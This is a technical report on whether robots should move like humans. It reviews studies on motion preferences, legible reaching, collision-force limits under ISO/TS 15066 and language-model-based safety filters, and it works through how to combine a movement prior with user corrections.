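The study had only 20 participants, so the lack of an overall preference is weak evidence that none exists. The smoothness result is more informative, but it probably overstates how rough people's own movements are, because showing a robot how to do a task is harder than doing it. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa mention earlier research in which novices struggled to give good demonstrations. Some participants may have wanted the robot to move more smoothly than they did in their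 demonstrations, but not more smoothly than they normally move. The tasks were also short.

This result is also in some tension with the finger-closing animations of Hirose and colleagues, in which a slightly rough movement ranked as the most natural. If both results are correct, the movement that looks most natural may be a little rougher than the one people want.

### Driving and being driven

Research on automated cars has found a similar gap between what people do and what they want. For *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through parts of the route in four styles: their own recorded driving, another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive one. The team changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that the students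 wouldn't recognise their own driving. They scored how defensive each style was using measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

On average, people preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own, though they mostly believed they were choosing their own. On each driving task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but between 46% and 67% misidentified the closest style. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs. The second measure had a correlation of only 0.40 with how defensively they had actually driven. One passenger said of their own recorded driving that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

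The preference for caution varied across people and tasks. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks, so the other six apparently liked their own best on all four. The difference was significant on only two tasks. On another task, several people had driven more defensively than any car the team offered, and the average choice was more aggressive than the average participant's driving. The simulator also didn't move, so passengers couldn't feel the braking.

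Later work mostly agrees. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, a simulator study from 2024, most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic, and only some preferred a style like their own. *MAVERIC* (2023) cites research in which people preferred defensive driving, and aggressive drivers preferred it even more than others did. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing* reports that drivers preferred a highly automated system even though its lane changes were quite different from their own. They may simply have liked not having to intervene.

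Basu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people prefer lower speeds when someone else is in control. A person waiting for a robot to bring coffee isn't in control either, so their own reaches may be a poor guide to the pace they want. Suppose someone would take two seconds to move the cup but wants the robot to take three. In the duration formula given earlier, $T$ is proportional to the sixth root of $w/c$, the weight on jerk divided by the weight on time. The robot's ratio must therefore be $1.5^6$, or about 11, times the ratio that fits the person's own movement.

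The driving research also contains some of the best evidence for the fourth premise. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022) asked 24 people in a moving simulator to rate three driving styles for comfort and naturalness. Two were recordings of human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive, and the third came from a machine-learning system that drove less like a human. People found both human styles more comfortable and more natural than the machine-learned one. So people can prefer more caution without preferring less humanlike driving. The defensive car in the experiment by Basu and colleagues also replayed a person's demonstration, so its passengers may have wanted a human driver who was more careful than they were.

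### Agreement about smoothness, disagreement about speed

A default is most useful where strangers want the same thing. Hostettler (2024), in *The Influence Of Demographic Variation On The Perception Of Industrial Robot Movements*, showed 930 people videos of an industrial arm moving in two ways and asked which they preferred. Each pair of movements differed in one feature:

| Feature | Choice | Share of people |
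|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Smooth, not nervous | 78% |
| Rotations | Conventional, not unconventional | 64% |
| Direction | From the side, not straight at the viewer | 61% |
| Range | Large, not small | 60% |
| Speed | Slow, not fast | 50% |

About 57% of men preferred the fast movement, and about 57% of women preferred the slow one. People aged 30 or under slightly preferred fast movement, and older people slightly preferred slow. Every group preferred smooth movement, including 81% of Europeans and 64% of Africans. A statistical model that used six facts about each person, including age, gender and education, predicted their preferred speed correctly only 60% of the time, against about 50% by chance, so it would make little sense to set a robot's speed from a user's age or gender.

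The paired-choice formula introduced earlier turns these shares into a prior. If 78% of people choose the smooth movement, the difference in cost between the two movements, multiplied by $\lambda$, is about 1.3. For speed, it is about zero. A prior fitted to these answers would clearly favour smooth movement but would not favour any particular speed. This suits the minimum-jerk model rather well, since that model also leaves the duration open.

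However, an even split could mean that hardly anyone cares about speed, or that half the population strongly wants each option. Forcing people to choose between two videos can't distinguish these possibilities. A robot can pick any reasonable speed if its users are indifferent, but should find out what each person wants if they are divided. The result for smoothness comes from a comparison with a deliberately nervous movement, which is easy to beat. The arm also wasn't doing a task, and the viewers watched it on a web page, at no physical risk.

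### Showing which cup the robot is reaching for

People sometimes want a robot to depart from the movement they expect because the departure makes its goal clearer. Suppose two cups stand side by side and the robot reaches for the one on the right. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call the reach *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* (2014) compares the difference to handwriting, which people make neater in a letter to a friend than in their own notes.

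Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, express both properties with one cost function. They assume that observers expect cheap movements, by the same exponential rule as the prior described earlier. The most predictable movement is then the cheapest one, which is exactly the default that a movement prior gives. An observer who doesn't know the goal can use Bayes' rule:

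$$P(G \mid \text{movement so far}) \propto P(G)\,e^{V_G(S) - V_G(Q)}$$

Here $S$ is where the gripper started, $Q$ is where it is now, and $V_G$ is the lowest cost of getting from a given place to goal $G$. A goal becomes more probable as the gripper makes progress towards it.

Suppose the cups are 40 cm ahead of the gripper, one 5 cm to the left and the other 5 cm to the right, and the cost function adds 0.5 for each centimetre of path. Halfway along the direct line to the right-hand cup, the gripper is 20.2 cm from that cup and 21.4 cm from the other. An observer who initially thought the two cups equally likely now gives the right-hand cup a probability of only 65%. If the gripper instead bows outwards and is 10 cm to the right of its starting position at this stage, the distances are 20.6 and 25.0 cm and the probability is 90%. This path is at least 2.7 cm longer than the direct one,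 so under the prior it is at most about a quarter as probable.

To find a legible movement, the robot maximises the probability of the correct goal averaged over the whole movement, giving the early part more weight. In a case like this one, the calculation would exaggerate the curve without limit. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore restrict how inefficient the movement can be. They found that exaggeration helped people recognise the goal up to a point, but too much confused them.

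Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), tested legible movement on a real task. A robot reached for one of several coloured cups while each of 18 people gathered the matching ingredients for tea. Every reach took the same time. When the cups were close together, people identified the right cup 33% sooner with the legible reach than with the predictable one. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible reach, although people felt about equally safe with both. The legible reach didn't help people finish the task significantly sooner, partly because some looked back at the robot to check their guess.

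Afterwards, people tended to rate the legible reach as *more* predictable than the direct one. Some described the legible reach as natural or direct, and some said, wrongly, that the direct reach had started toward the wrong cup. The team then asked 16 other people to only watch videos. About 70% of the time, they said the direct reach was closer to what they had expected. So having to coordinate with the robot seems to have changed what people believed they had expected.

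The passengers in the driving experiment similarly mistook the style they liked for their own. In both cases, people may have liked a movement first and then concluded that it was natural or familiar. This weakens the evidence from Huber and colleagues that people were more comfortable with movements they rated as humanlike, since comfort could have raised those ratings. To avoid this problem, researchers could ask one group which movements look natural, then have a different group receive an actual cup and say which movements they prefer.

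Legible movement can also slow a task down. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and a robot jointly controlled an arm. When the robot moved in a way that showed which goal it had inferred, people put in 27% less effort, but the task took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. For "bring me the coffee", with one cup and one person at the table, the direct path already makes the goal obvious. With two people, the robot might do better to curve towards the one who asked.

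To move legibly, a robot still needs a model of the movement people expect, so that it can depart from it usefully. But a model of human reaching may be the wrong one. Dragan and Srinivasa tested their predictions online with 432 people. The direct reach matched expectations better than the curved one for a moving dot and for a person, but not for HERB, a two-armed robot. When they asked five more people how HERB would reach, they got five different answers. One person thought its big hand would have to swing wide to avoid the other object, another thought the robot would be more careful than a human, and a third thought it would move one joint at a time.

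### How far people get used to a robot

If people's expectations of robots vary so much, perhaps people could adapt to the way a robot already moves. In their familiarization experiments, Dragan and Srinivasa asked 25 people to imagine how HERB would reach for a bottle and then to pick the movement they expected from three videos. Participants picked HERB's actual movement 62% of the time, and 77% of the time after watching 13 examples of how it reaches.

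The researchers then changed the cost function so that HERB used its wrist less and its shoulder more, unlike a person reaching. A new group of 24 people started at 34%, about chance, and reached only 48%. Showing further groups 21 or 29 examples didn't help. So people adapt only partly to an odd way of moving, at least within one session. Someone who lives with a robot for months might adapt further.

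This supports starting with a movement that people find natural from the outset. But it doesn't show that the movement has to come from models of people, because the more predictable version came from a standard motion planner that used no recordings of human movement. The planner penalised speed equally in every joint and kept the arm away from obstacles.

Familiarity can also make people too trusting. Sixteen people stood as close to HERB as they could while still feeling sure its arm wouldn't hit them. After watching the examples, they stood about 19 cm closer on average, and half of them were then too close to be safe.

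### Replies on behalf of the proposal

A defender can answer that a prior only has to be better than the alternatives before there is any evidence of what a person wants. If preferences vary as much as Hertel and colleagues found, no single default could be everyone's favourite. The realistic alternative is usually movement the robot learned from its operators, and people who want a robot to move more smoothly than their own demonstrations would probably dislike an operator's hesitations too.

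This seems right, but accepting it means giving up the claim that people want human movement in particular. Any smooth default might be better than the inherited one, even a planner's movement that isn't based on motor-control science. The same argument also supports a small $\lambda$, so that a person's first correction outweighs the prior.

The result about smoothness is a more direct defence. The people Hirose and colleagues recorded moved less smoothly than the minimum-jerk formula predicts, so someone who wants the robot to move more smoothly than they do is asking for movement closer to what the formula predicts.

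If people want a robot to move more smoothly than they do, the formula would be succeeding because people like smoothness, not because it describes how they move. Where people depart from the formula, the robot should still follow it. A model that fits human recordings better, roughness included, may therefore be a worse default. The start of this report mentioned that engineers could copy recordings of people if no simple formula described their movement. But a robot that imitated people faithfully would reproduce the roughness they don't want from it.

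Even then, the smoothest movement won't always be best, because how smooth people wanted a movement to be depended on the task. Closing a dishwasher, for example, might call for a firm push.

Another possible reply is that researchers have been recording people in the wrong role. A driver with a nervous passenger, or a nurse carrying a hot drink to a patient, may move much as people would like a robot to move. A model fitted to people doing things for others might therefore predict preferences better than one fitted to people reaching for their own targets. To test this, researchers could record people carrying a full cup for themselves and for someone else, and ask them which movement they would want from a robot. But if the model fitted to carrying for someone else predicted their answers better, that would be because the researchers had chosen to record careful people looking after others.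 Engineers can use the cost function to describe how those people move, but they would need some other reason to choose them as the people to copy.

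## Safety: what a model of human movement cannot supply

The fifth premise, that humanlike movement stays safe when a robot performs it, is false as it stands. The minimum-jerk formula has no term for the coffee, the laptop or anyone's face, and it gives the same trajectory for a light arm as for a heavy one. A robot needs separate limits that account for these things, and a movement model can then help it choose among the movements within those limits.

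### Smooth movements that spill

When a cup accelerates steadily, the surface of the coffee tilts until its slope equals $a/g$, where $a$ is the cup's acceleration and $g$ is 9.8 m/s². In a cup of radius $r$, the coffee at the back edge rises by

$$h = \frac{ra}{g}$$

At the peak acceleration of a minimum-jerk movement over 0.4 m, the rise in a cup of radius 4 cm is:

| Duration | Peak acceleration | Rise at the edge |
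|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.58 m/s² | 0.2 cm |
| 1 s | 2.3 m/s² | 0.9 cm |
| 0.7 s | 4.7 m/s² | 1.9 cm |

If the coffee starts 1 cm below the rim, the 0.7-second movement spills it, even though it is a minimum-jerk movement like the other two. The coffee spills when the movement takes less than about 0.97 seconds, which isn't far below the 1.2 seconds people typically take to hand something over.

These figures ignore sloshing. If a cup starts with a jolt, the coffee can briefly rise to nearly twice the steady height, so smoothness does help. The one-second trapezoidal movement described earlier accelerates at only 1.8 m/s², which gives a steady rise of 0.7 cm, but its sudden start could take the coffee to almost 1.5 cm. Still, penalising jerk doesn't determine how fast a robot can safely move a given cup. That requires a limit on acceleration, which for this cup is $g/4$, or 2.45 m/s², minus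 some margin for sloshing.

### The same movement with a heavier arm

The one-second movement peaks at 0.75 m/s. If a person's arm has an *effective mass* of 1.5 kg, meaning it acts like a 1.5 kg weight at the point of contact, it hits with about 0.4 J of kinetic energy at that speed. A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg has 2.8 J at the same speed.

How much this matters depends on what the arm hits. The usual way to work it out comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for industrial robots that work beside people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct how its limits arise:

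1. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when pain began.
2. The specification sets a maximum force for each body region. For impacts shorter than half a second it allows twice as much, except on the face and the rest of the head.
3. It models a collision as a robot of mass $m_R$ running into a body part of mass $m_H$, with a spring of stiffness $k$ between them to represent soft tissue. When the spring is most compressed, the two masses are moving together, and the spring has absorbed $\frac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, where $v$ is the speed of impact and $\mu = m_Rm_H/(m_R+m_H)$.
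4. A spring pushing back with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

The same equation gives the force of an impact, $F = v\sqrt{\mu k}$. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the specification's values for each body region. At 0.75 m/s they give:

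| What the arm hits | Limit | Force from 1.5 kg | Force from 10 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hand that is free to move | 280 N | 134 N | 155 N |
| The chest | 280 N | 143 N | 335 N |
| The face | 65 N | 217 N | 359 N |
| A hand pinned against the table | 140 N | 252 N | 650 N |

The extra mass makes little difference in a collision with a free hand, because the hand is light and gets knocked out of the way. It makes a large difference for the chest, and an even larger one for a pinned hand. For the pinned hand, the calculation treats $m_H$ as infinite, as Zanella and colleagues recommend, and ignores the robot's motors, which might keep pushing.

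The row for the face is the most difficult for the proposal, because even the light arm exceeds the limit by a factor of three. People pass cups near each other's faces without much trouble because they watch where the other person's head is and steer away from it. A robot that copies only the trajectory of their movements doesn't take that precaution.

Slowing down reduces the force in proportion, but even at the four-second pace, the heavy arm would hit a face with 90 N. The gentle end of a minimum-jerk movement doesn't give much protection either. In the one-second movement, the arm is still travelling at 0.64 m/s with 10 cm to go, so someone who leans forward to take the cup may be hit at close to full speed.

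### How far to trust the limits

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robot systems, ISO 10218-2, in 2025. According to Zanella and colleagues, the revision adopted the contact limits unchanged. It also stopped classifying robots as collaborative and now applies the term only to particular applications, so the same arm might be acceptable when it holds a sponge but not when it holds a knife.

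These limits don't formally apply to a robot that brings coffee at home, because ISO (2025) excludes service robots and household products from the standard. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots (ISO, 2014). By June 2026, its replacement was a final draft awaiting approval. ISO says it considers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. The industrial limits are therefore only a guide for the coffee robot, and they may be too permissive for some of its users, since the people who most need a robot to fetch things are often not healthy adults.

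Some engineers think the limits are too strict. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the speed limit "severely conservative", mainly because the specification crudely estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load, and assumes that the robot and the person don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues agree that the mass estimate is often too high, though in some postures it is too low. They reject the objection about bouncing because the force peaks before any bounce. They also think the specification may be too lenient when a body part is trapped.

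Collision measurements give some support to both sides. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports that impact forces at 0.2 to 0.7 m/s never exceeded 280 N, even with an industrial robot that didn't detect the collision. That is reassuring for a free hand, but not for a face, where the force limit is less than a quarter of the hand's.

Limits on impact force should be hard constraints, whatever their exact values. If impact force were just another term in the robot's objective, a user who said "hurry" would raise the force with which the robot might hit someone, perhaps a child who had no part in the request. Pain thresholds also don't depend on how impatient the user is, so there is no reason to change the limit when the user wants the robot to move faster.

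A hard constraint can vary with circumstances. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for the Franka Panda, a common research arm, with an empty gripper. If the robot can detect that it could only hit a hand with room to move, it can travel at about 2.2 m/s on average, compared with about 0.22 m/s for a face. If it can't detect which body part is in the way, or whether that part could be trapped, the limit falls to about 0.10 m/s, and a minimum-jerk movement of 0.4 m takes 7.5 seconds. Better cameras might therefore help the coffee drinker more than a better model of human reaching would.

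### Feeling safe and being safe

Engineers often want people to feel safe as well as be safe. *Perceived safety* is how safe people think they are near a robot and how comfortable they feel. It can be low even when the physical risk is negligible. *Safe Spot* (2024) lists familiarity, predictability, a sense of control and trust among the things that affect it. Humanlike movement could improve several of these without changing the force of an impact.

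*Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* (Karwowski, Szynkiewicz and Niewiadomska-Szynkiewicz, 2024), a review of how robots should move around people, treats physical safety, perceived safety and naturalness as three separate requirements. It says that naturalness doesn't affect people's safety but does affect whether people find a robot trustworthy.

A movement that reassures people could increase the risk of injury even if the robot does nothing differently, because trust changes what people do. In the handover experiments, some people felt safer when the robot made minimum-jerk movements. Getting used to a robot's reaches also led some people to stand too close to its arm.

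Human-like movement could also mislead people about the robot's weight. Online viewers judged a cup to be lighter when the robot handling it moved faster. Similarly, people might think a 10 kg arm is lighter than it is because it moves like a human arm, and casually reach underneath as it puts the cup down. Researchers could test this by running the same trajectory on a light arm and a heavy arm that look alike, and measuring how close people let their hands come.

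*Integrating Perceptions* (2025) also points out that a robot can meet strict safety standards and still seem threatening, and that few people would keep using one that frightened them. It proposes adding a criterion for perceived safety to the physical limits, which is better than substituting one for the other. People's ratings of how safe a robot seems can then justify making it slower than the physical limits require, but never faster than they allow.

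### Hazards that depend on what things are

A robot can also do harm without touching anyone. An ordinary collision checker treats the air above a laptop as free space. This is fine when the robot is carrying a dry sponge but not when it is carrying a full cup of coffee, because the risk depends on what the objects are rather than on their shapes.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a system to handle hazards of this kind. It works in four steps:

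1. Cameras map the scene, and software labels each object.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, considers what the robot is holding and each object nearby. It answers three kinds of question: whether any position relative to the object is unsafe (such as *above*), whether the robot should approach it with caution, and whether the robot may rotate what it is holding.
3. Software turns the answers into geometry. For "not above the laptop", it extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the robot's reach.
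4. A *safety filter* checks each command 45 times a second. It replaces an unsafe command with the closest one that meets the constraints.

The filter uses a *control barrier function*, which limits how fast the robot may approach a forbidden region. If $h$ measures how far away the region is, the rule is

$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha(h)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a function that shrinks to zero at the boundary. Suppose $h$ is a distance in metres and $\alpha(h) = 2h$. The cup may then approach the space above the laptop at 0.6 m/s from 30 cm away, at 0.2 m/s from 10 cm away, and not at all once it reaches the edge. For objects that call for caution, the system uses a smaller $\alpha$. In one demonstration, the team divided it by four. So this kind of caution, unlike a single speed multiplier, slows the robot only as it nears the hazard.

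The team tested the filter on a real robot arm that a person steered by remote control. With a cup of water near a laptop and some books, the unfiltered commands broke at least one constraint 59% of the time. A filter with only geometric constraints, such as avoiding collisions, reduced this to 42%, and the full system reduced it to zero. The gripper's median rotation speed was 75% lower with a cup of water than with a dry sponge.

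The guarantee is weaker for rotation than for position, because the limits on position are hard constraints and the limit on rotation is only a penalty. The team chose a penalty because a strict limit might sometimes leave the robot with no permitted command. Limiting the speed of rotation also doesn't keep a cup level, so the cup could still tip slowly and spill. For coffee, a designer would also want a hard limit on the angle.

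The count of zero violations also covers only the listed constraints, so it would not include a hazard that the language model missed. On a test set of more than 50 constraints, GPT-4o found 99% of the necessary ones when the team asked about each possibility separately, but about 40% of the constraints it proposed were unnecessary. When the team asked for everything at once, it found only 78% of the necessary ones. The team had adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on such data, so the model could do worse in an unfamiliar kitchen. Unnecessary constraints are less dangerous than missing ones, though they could make the robot take a long path around a harmless object such as a placemat. The scenes were also static, so they did not test whether the robot could avoid something that moves, such as a person's face.

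Finding the right constraints still seems to be the weak point. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) gave a planner a library of 93 written safety rules and trained a small network to pick those relevant to each task. In new scenes, the network found only 37% of the relevant rules. A second model then checks each plan and sends it back if something is missing. The best version of this second model made the right decision about 98% of the time. But when the whole system ran on successive groups of ten scenes, human reviewers judged only two to five final plans in each group both safe and complete.

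Planning at this level can have the robot move objects out of the way before it carries out a task, which a filter can't do. In one demonstration by Wu and colleagues, the robot moved a pair of scissors before placing a roll of tape. Similarly, a robot might push the laptop aside before carrying the coffee across. Wu and colleagues stress that this planning doesn't replace safety control of the motion itself.

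In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026) restrict the language model more tightly. It can request actions such as "pick" and "pour", but it can't specify a trajectory. Software rejects any request that names an object not in the scene or a tilt outside the permitted range. A motion planner then works out the movement and checks it for collisions before the arm moves. The robot poured successfully in up to 80% of trials. However, the checks don't model the liquid, so a movement could pass them all and still cause a spill.

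Safety filters that accept new constraints in words may eventually replace fixed lists of constraints. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained such a filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*. It reduced violations and partly generalized to constraints that were not in its training data, but it is not yet good enough for a robot handling hot coffee near a child.

Safety filters also work on movements that don't come from motor-control science. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes several that can be added to vision-language-action models without changing the underlying network. An engineer can therefore filter the movements a robot learned from its operators as easily as humanlike ones, so safety is not a reason to prefer either.

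### Whether human care already covers the hazards

A defender of the fifth premise could reply that people move carefully. They slow down when carrying a full glass, and they seldom swing coffee over a keyboard. A model fitted to people carrying cups around laptops would reproduce both habits without anyone writing a rule.

This is partly right. Such recordings would improve the default and could also help find constraints. If hundreds of people carry cups round a laptop and nobody carries one over it, that is good evidence of a hazard, perhaps better than a language model's output.

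But the recordings can't supply the limits. People's caution suits a human arm, which is light, gives way when it bumps into something and belongs to someone who is watching. Recordings of ordinary days also contain few accidents, so they show roughly where people feel comfortable but not where the danger starts. And a prior of the form $e^{-\lambda C}$ gives every movement some probability, however bad it is. If $C$ is 5 higher for the route over the laptop than for the route round it, then with $\lambda = 1$ the route over the laptop is still about 1/150 as probable. That is a sensible way to represent a preference, but a robot that brings coffee every day for a few years could carry it over the laptop several times.

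### Constraints first, then preferences

The better arrangement is to apply the constraints first and use the movement model on whatever remains:

$$P(\text{movement}) \propto \begin{cases} e^{-\lambda C} & \text{if the movement meets every constraint} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the coffee, the constraints might cover the cup's tilt and acceleration, the force of a possible impact, the space above the laptop and the distance from the face. Many movements would satisfy all these constraints, including some slow, jerky ones that nobody would like. The movement model can rank the movements that satisfy them. Unsafe movements have a probability of zero, so no value of $\lambda$ can make the robot choose one.

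The constraints can change which movement is best, so it isn't enough to compute the usual minimum-jerk trajectory and slow it down. Suppose the robot must stay below 0.22 m/s because of the face. A minimum-jerk movement stretched to meet this limit takes about 3.5 seconds and reaches the limit only for an instant. If the robot instead takes half a second to speed up, cruises at the limit and takes half a second to slow down, it arrives in about 2.3 seconds. This speed profile is close to the trapezoidal profile of an industrial robot with the corners rounded off. The handover experiments did not test whether people would mind the difference.

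It also matters when the robot applies the constraints. A filter that intervenes at the last moment may replace a smooth movement with an abrupt swerve. If the planner accounts for the laptop from the start, the robot can curve round it smoothly, leaving the filter to handle unexpected events.

Sometimes the constraints conflict. Suppose the cup is moving at 0.75 m/s when the person suddenly leans in. Braking within the cup's limit of 2.45 m/s² takes 11 cm, even if the robot reacts instantly. Braking harder would protect the person's face but could throw hot coffee at them. The designer has to decide which constraint takes priority, or keep the robot slow enough near people to satisfy both.

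## Combining a movement prior with words, context and corrections

A robot can use a model of human movement as a first guess about what a person wants, then revise the guess using the scene, the person's words and any corrections. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give the first guess. If the robot gives it too much, it will hardly respond when the person corrects it.

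### From a cost to a prior

In the exponential rule, $P(\text{movement}) \propto e^{-\lambda C}$, the strength $\lambda$ (some papers write $b$ or $\beta$) sets how quickly the probability falls as movements get worse than the default. It does not affect which movement is the default.

Duration is a good example. Take the earlier cost that adds a price $c$ per second to the jerk, and consider only the smoothest movement for each duration. Near the best duration $T^*$, the prior on the logarithm of the duration is roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation, or spread, of

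$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{6\lambda cT^*}}$$

Logarithms are convenient here because they treat halving and doubling as equally large changes. If the best duration is 1 second, $\lambda c = 1.85$ per second gives a spread of 0.3, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 0.74 and 1.35 seconds. Making $\lambda$ nine times as large cuts the spread to 0.1 and narrows this range to between 0.90 and 1.11 seconds.

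### Adding evidence

Let $\xi$ be the movement the person wants. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\xi \mid \text{scene, words, correction}) \propto P(\xi \mid \text{scene})\,P(\text{words} \mid \xi)\,P(\text{correction} \mid \xi)$$

The first factor is the prior, and the other two are the probabilities that someone who wanted $\xi$ would say those words and make that correction. Multiplying them assumes that the words and the correction are separate pieces of evidence. This assumption is doubtful when a startled person shouts and shoves the robot's arm at the same moment, and counting both in full would make the robot too confident.

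The scene changes the prior itself. For example, the nearly full cup described earlier spills if the robot carries it 0.4 m in less than about 0.97 seconds, so a hard constraint rules those movements out. If the prior is centred on 1 second with a spread of 0.3 seconds, the constraint removes 46% of its probability, and the median of the rest is about 1.2 seconds.

Words mostly give relative information. "A bit slower" suggests that the person wants the robot to take more time than it just did, perhaps 1.3 times as much, with a wide margin of error. The tempo control described earlier multiplies the speed by a fixed number, which amounts to assuming no margin of error.

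### A correction to the duration

Suppose the prior is centred on 1 second. The person holds the arm back as it moves, and the robot estimates from this that they want 2 seconds, with a spread of 0.2 because people correct imprecisely. (These numbers are invented.) If both distributions are bell curves in log-duration, the best new estimate is an average weighted by one over each spread squared:

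$$\ln T = \frac{\ln 1/\sigma_0^2 + \ln 2/0.2^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + 1/0.2^2}$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the spread of the prior. With $\sigma_0 = 0.3$, this is $17.3/36.1 = 0.48$, or about 1.6 seconds. With $\sigma_0 = 0.1$, it is $17.3/125 = 0.14$, or about 1.15 seconds.

| Spread of the prior | Weight on the prior | New duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.15 s |
| 0.3 | 31% | 1.6 s |
| 0.45 | 17% | 1.8 s |
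| No prior | 0% | 2.0 s |

With the narrowest prior, a person who asks for twice the time gets only 15% more, and would have to make the same correction nine times to reach 1.6 seconds. The robot also ends up more confident in its poor estimate, with a remaining spread of 0.09 compared with 0.17 for the prior that started at 0.3. This overconfidence most harms people who differ most from the average, such as someone with a tremor who needs the cup to arrive slowly.

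Having no prior isn't ideal either, because the robot would treat every clumsy push as an accurate sign of what the person wants and would have nothing to guide it before the first correction.

A robot could notice that its prior is too narrow. With a spread of 0.1, a correction this far from the default should happen only about once in 500 times, compared with about once in 18 with a spread of 0.3. If such corrections keep happening, the robot should widen its prior.

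### Setting the spread from data

Engineers can estimate a movement prior's spread by measuring how much people's movements vary. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) describes a simulated person who hands things over with minimum-jerk movements. The minimum-jerk formula has no parameters to learn from data, so the researchers fitted bell curves to the starting points, end points and durations in human recordings and drew values from those curves.

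The pointing experiment by Berret and colleagues gives a rough idea of a realistic spread. Its 38 participants had average speeds ranging from 20 to 84 degrees per second. If the logarithms of the speeds follow a bell curve, the range in a group that size should cover about 4.3 standard deviations, so the spread is about 0.33. A prior with a spread of 0.1 would therefore be much too narrow, even for describing how people themselves move.

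The spread should be wider still for what people want from a robot, because many people want it to move differently from the way they do. If that difference varies between people with a spread of 0.3, the combined spread is $\sqrt{0.33^2 + 0.3^2}$, or about 0.45, and the correction in the example brings the duration to 1.8 seconds. It would be better to let a sample of people adjust a real robot until they are satisfied, then measure the spread of their choices. After a robot has worked for someone for a few weeks, it can switch to a narrower prior centred on that person's choices.

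### Learning from demonstrations

Several existing methods could supply the evidence for these updates. Each starts from some default, which a movement model might improve on.

The closest fit is the method that Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023), in *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, developed for carrying objects past an obstacle. A person guides the arm by hand, and the robot compares this demonstration with its own plan. It scores both on *features*, which are measurable properties such as height above the table, distance from the obstacle and speed. It then adjusts the weight on each feature:

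$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\left(\Phi_{\text{person}} - \Phi_{\text{robot}}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\Phi$ is the total of each feature over the movement, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the person kept further from the obstacle than the robot had planned to, the weight on distance increases.

The robot chooses the path first and then the timing along it. When one calculation handles both, they interfere with each other. For example, a reward for high speed can make the robot take a longer path. People can also demonstrate the route and the pace separately, so they don't have to get both right in one attempt.

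Fourteen people taught a robot arm to move tomatoes this way, and spent an average of 16.5 seconds guiding it before they were satisfied. Most wanted a constant medium speed, but at least one wanted the robot to slow down near the obstacle and at least one wanted it to speed up. The team didn't compare the method with another in this experiment, and used a simpler way of learning speed because the full calculation could take three minutes.

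Before anyone teaches it, this robot favours a short path, keeps acceleration low and moves at a low, safe speed that the designers chose. A motor-control prior could replace nearly all of these defaults. The minimum-jerk formula would supply the smoothness and a duration model would set the pace. The rule for learning from demonstrations could stay the same.

### Learning from words and pushes

A push on a robot's arm is often ambiguous. If someone pulls the cup back and to the left, they might want it to go more slowly, keep away from the laptop, or both. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, in *QuickLAP*, use what the person says at that moment to interpret the push. They assume that the probability of a correction grows with how much it improves the movement by the person's own standards, and shrinks with its size:

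$$P(\text{correction} \mid \theta) \propto e^{\theta\cdot\Delta\Phi - \eta\lVert\xi_H - \xi_R\rVert^2}$$

$\Delta\Phi$ is the change in the features, $\xi_R$ is the robot's planned movement, $\xi_H$ is the corrected one, and $\eta$ is how reluctant people are to make large corrections. A language model reads the person's words and estimates which features they concern, how far each weight should shift ($\mu_i$) and how uncertain that shift is (the variance $s_i^2$). The update for each feature is

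$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \frac{s_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{1 + s_i^2/p_i^2}$$

where $p_i^2$ is the variance of the prior. If the words are clear, $s_i$ is close to zero and the weight moves by $\mu_i$. If they are vague, $s_i$ is large and the push determines the change.

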